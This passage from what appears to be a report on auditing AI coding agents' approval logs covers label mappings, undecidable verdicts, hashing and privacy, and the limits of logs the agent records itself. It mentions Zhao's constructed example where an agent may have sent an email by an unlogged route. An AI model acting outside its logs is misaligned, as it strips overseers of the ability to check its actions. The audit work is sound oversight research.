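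Of the 36 answers, 19 survive, 15 become undecidable and 2 are wrong. These figures don't predict results on real logs, because the records include many difficult cases by design.

For comparison, a simpler mapping could treat every source label that begins with "user" as a person and everything else as not a person. It would give seven right answers and five wrong ones to the question about a person. The longer mapping gives six right answers, five undecidable ones and one wrong one. Four of the undecidable answers replace the simpler mapping's errors. The fifth replaces a right answer, for the Codex decision with no row, which the simpler mapping gets right by luck.

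Most of the undecidable answers have an obvious remedy. The web service's own log would show that Lee approved the request. A history of the developer's saved rules would show what the nightly job could do on that date. One experiment with the old version of Codex could settle every record that has the old label.

The long email can't be judged from Claude Code's exported events because Claude Code truncates any argument longer than 512 characters and limits the combined arguments of a call to about 4,000. An auditor who needs the full text has to get it from the mail system.

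Questions about standing rules are harder to answer, because the event doesn't identify the rule that matched. Since version 2.1.274, Claude Code can export a hash of the company's managed settings. A company that keeps a copy of each version can use the hash to find out which policy the machine had, but not which rule matched.

No mapping could have prevented the two wrong answers. Claude Code couldn't distinguish the script from Ortiz, so it recorded that a person had chosen "Yes". Codex recorded a real approval, but only the company's personnel or access records would show that Ortiz no longer had the authority to give it.

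Even the correct "yes" answers are weak evidence by Zhao's standard. Zhao proves that if only the audited party records the approvals, no sound rule can support the claim that a person approved every action. The answers in the table assume that Codex and Claude Code recorded events honestly. To remove that assumption, the company needs a separate server that records approvals and blocks any action that lacks one.

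In a round-trip test, the converter also had to restore the twelve records' original labels from the shared fields, without reading the stored source value. It could restore 11 of them, because within one product, version and session type, each row has a different combination of approver kind and duration. The exception was the Codex decision with no row, whose label the converter can restore only if it has kept the original. The commands and arguments also have to come from the source record, because the shared record contains only a hash of them.

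The two misleading records came back from the round trip unchanged, so a round trip can show that the converter preserved a label but not that the label was true. The shared record also cannot turn a Codex label into a Claude Code one. Claude Code has no label reserved for an automated reviewer, so the closest choice would be "hook", which is ambiguous.

### Costs and objections

The most serious drawback is the risk to privacy. To show exactly what an agent did, a company has to keep commands and their arguments, which can include passwords, customer names or the text of private emails. Anthropic advises turning on tool details only if the company has approved its collector to hold such content. The shared record reduces the risk because it contains a hash instead of the command. Most readers would need only the shared record, so the company could limit access to the source records.

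A hash isn't always private, though. Someone who suspects that an agent ran a certain short command can hash that command and compare the results. Anthropic leaves the hash of managed settings off by default because an outsider could work out a short policy by hashing guesses. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, would be safer. Removing a name from a source record changes the record's hash, but if the company hashes each field separately, it can delete one field and still verify the rest.

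Storage is less of a problem. If 500 developers each make 400 tool calls a day and each call takes 10 kilobytes, the company adds 2 gigabytes a day, or about 260 gigabytes over 130 working days, which is modest for a company of its size. Keeping full copies of every model request and response would take far more space, but answering questions about approvals rarely requires them.

Upkeep would probably cost more than storage, since somebody has to check the mapping whenever the company upgrades an agent. A sensible check is a short script that triggers each kind of approval on a test machine and compares the labels with the mapping. A person would still have to read the release notes, because a vendor can change what a label means in a situation the script doesn't cover. Semantic contracts would reduce this work if vendors kept to them.

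A company should keep its raw logs, and one that uses a single version of one agent may need little more than those logs and a page of notes. But the label "user_permanent" is as ambiguous in a raw log as it is after conversion. Without a shared mapping, every analyst has to interpret the label again, and two analysts may reach different answers.

Raw logs can also be incomplete. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The agent's log can't show which happened.

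A stronger objection is that language models can work out the meaning later, so companies needn't agree on labels now. OpenAI's security team already has an AI agent that uses Codex's logs to help explain alerts from other security software. Wang and colleagues describe FOAP, a system that uses a language model to convert agent events as they arrive and keeps the raw events. It handles unfamiliar formats better than fixed rules do, but in tests of a prototype, conversion could fail more often when the events were more varied.

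Better models will probably reduce such failures, and current models could already help by drafting mapping rows or spotting changed labels in release notes. But models can't recover a fact that the records don't contain. OpenAI's agent can take approvals into account because Codex's logs include them. Zhao's proof about different histories that leave identical records also applies to language models, so a model's "yes" in such a case is a guess.

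Vispute and Kadam make a similar argument about an agent's reasons. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure checks a network component. The tool call is the same whether the agent planned to test each layer in turn or noticed a clue in the error message. Vispute and Kadam accept that a model could sometimes find the reason in the agent's messages, but the agent may not have stated it, or may have made it up afterwards. An approval is easier to record than a reason, so there is even less excuse for leaving it to be guessed.

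### Which safeguards have evidence from agent data

Most of the rules in the mapping come from health records or ontology alignment, and few have been tried on agent logs.

| Safeguard | Evidence from agent data | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| A log outside the agent's software | it caught all 28 planted errors in the experiment by Dai and colleagues | financial auditors check a company's books against outside confirmations |
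| Keeping the source record | FOAP does this, but Wang and colleagues report no test of its value for audits | it let researchers in New York measure conversion errors |
| Never turning an unspecified approver into a person | none | logical repair of alignments works on the same principle |
| A reason for every missing value | none | HL7 has codes for this, but some products fill them in badly |
| A task for every unmapped value | none | GP2GP uses such tasks, but nobody has published an error rate |
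| New mapping versions for new labels | OpenAI's change shows the need, but nobody has tested the remedy | updates to OHDSI's vocabularies affected 57% of patient definitions |
| The "undecidable" verdict | none, since Zhao's cases are constructed | the underlying logic is the same as in database theory |
| Semantic contracts | none, since Wang and colleagues only propose them | hospitals that share OHDSI's mappings have something similar |

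Zhao describes an experiment that could fill some of these gaps. Researchers would start with complete records that contain known violations, then delete fields or whole records and sign the shortened log again. They would count the correct verdicts, the correct "undecidable" answers and the false accusations, and measure how long each check took. They could also test a mapping by running the same records through a converter and comparing the verdicts before and after.
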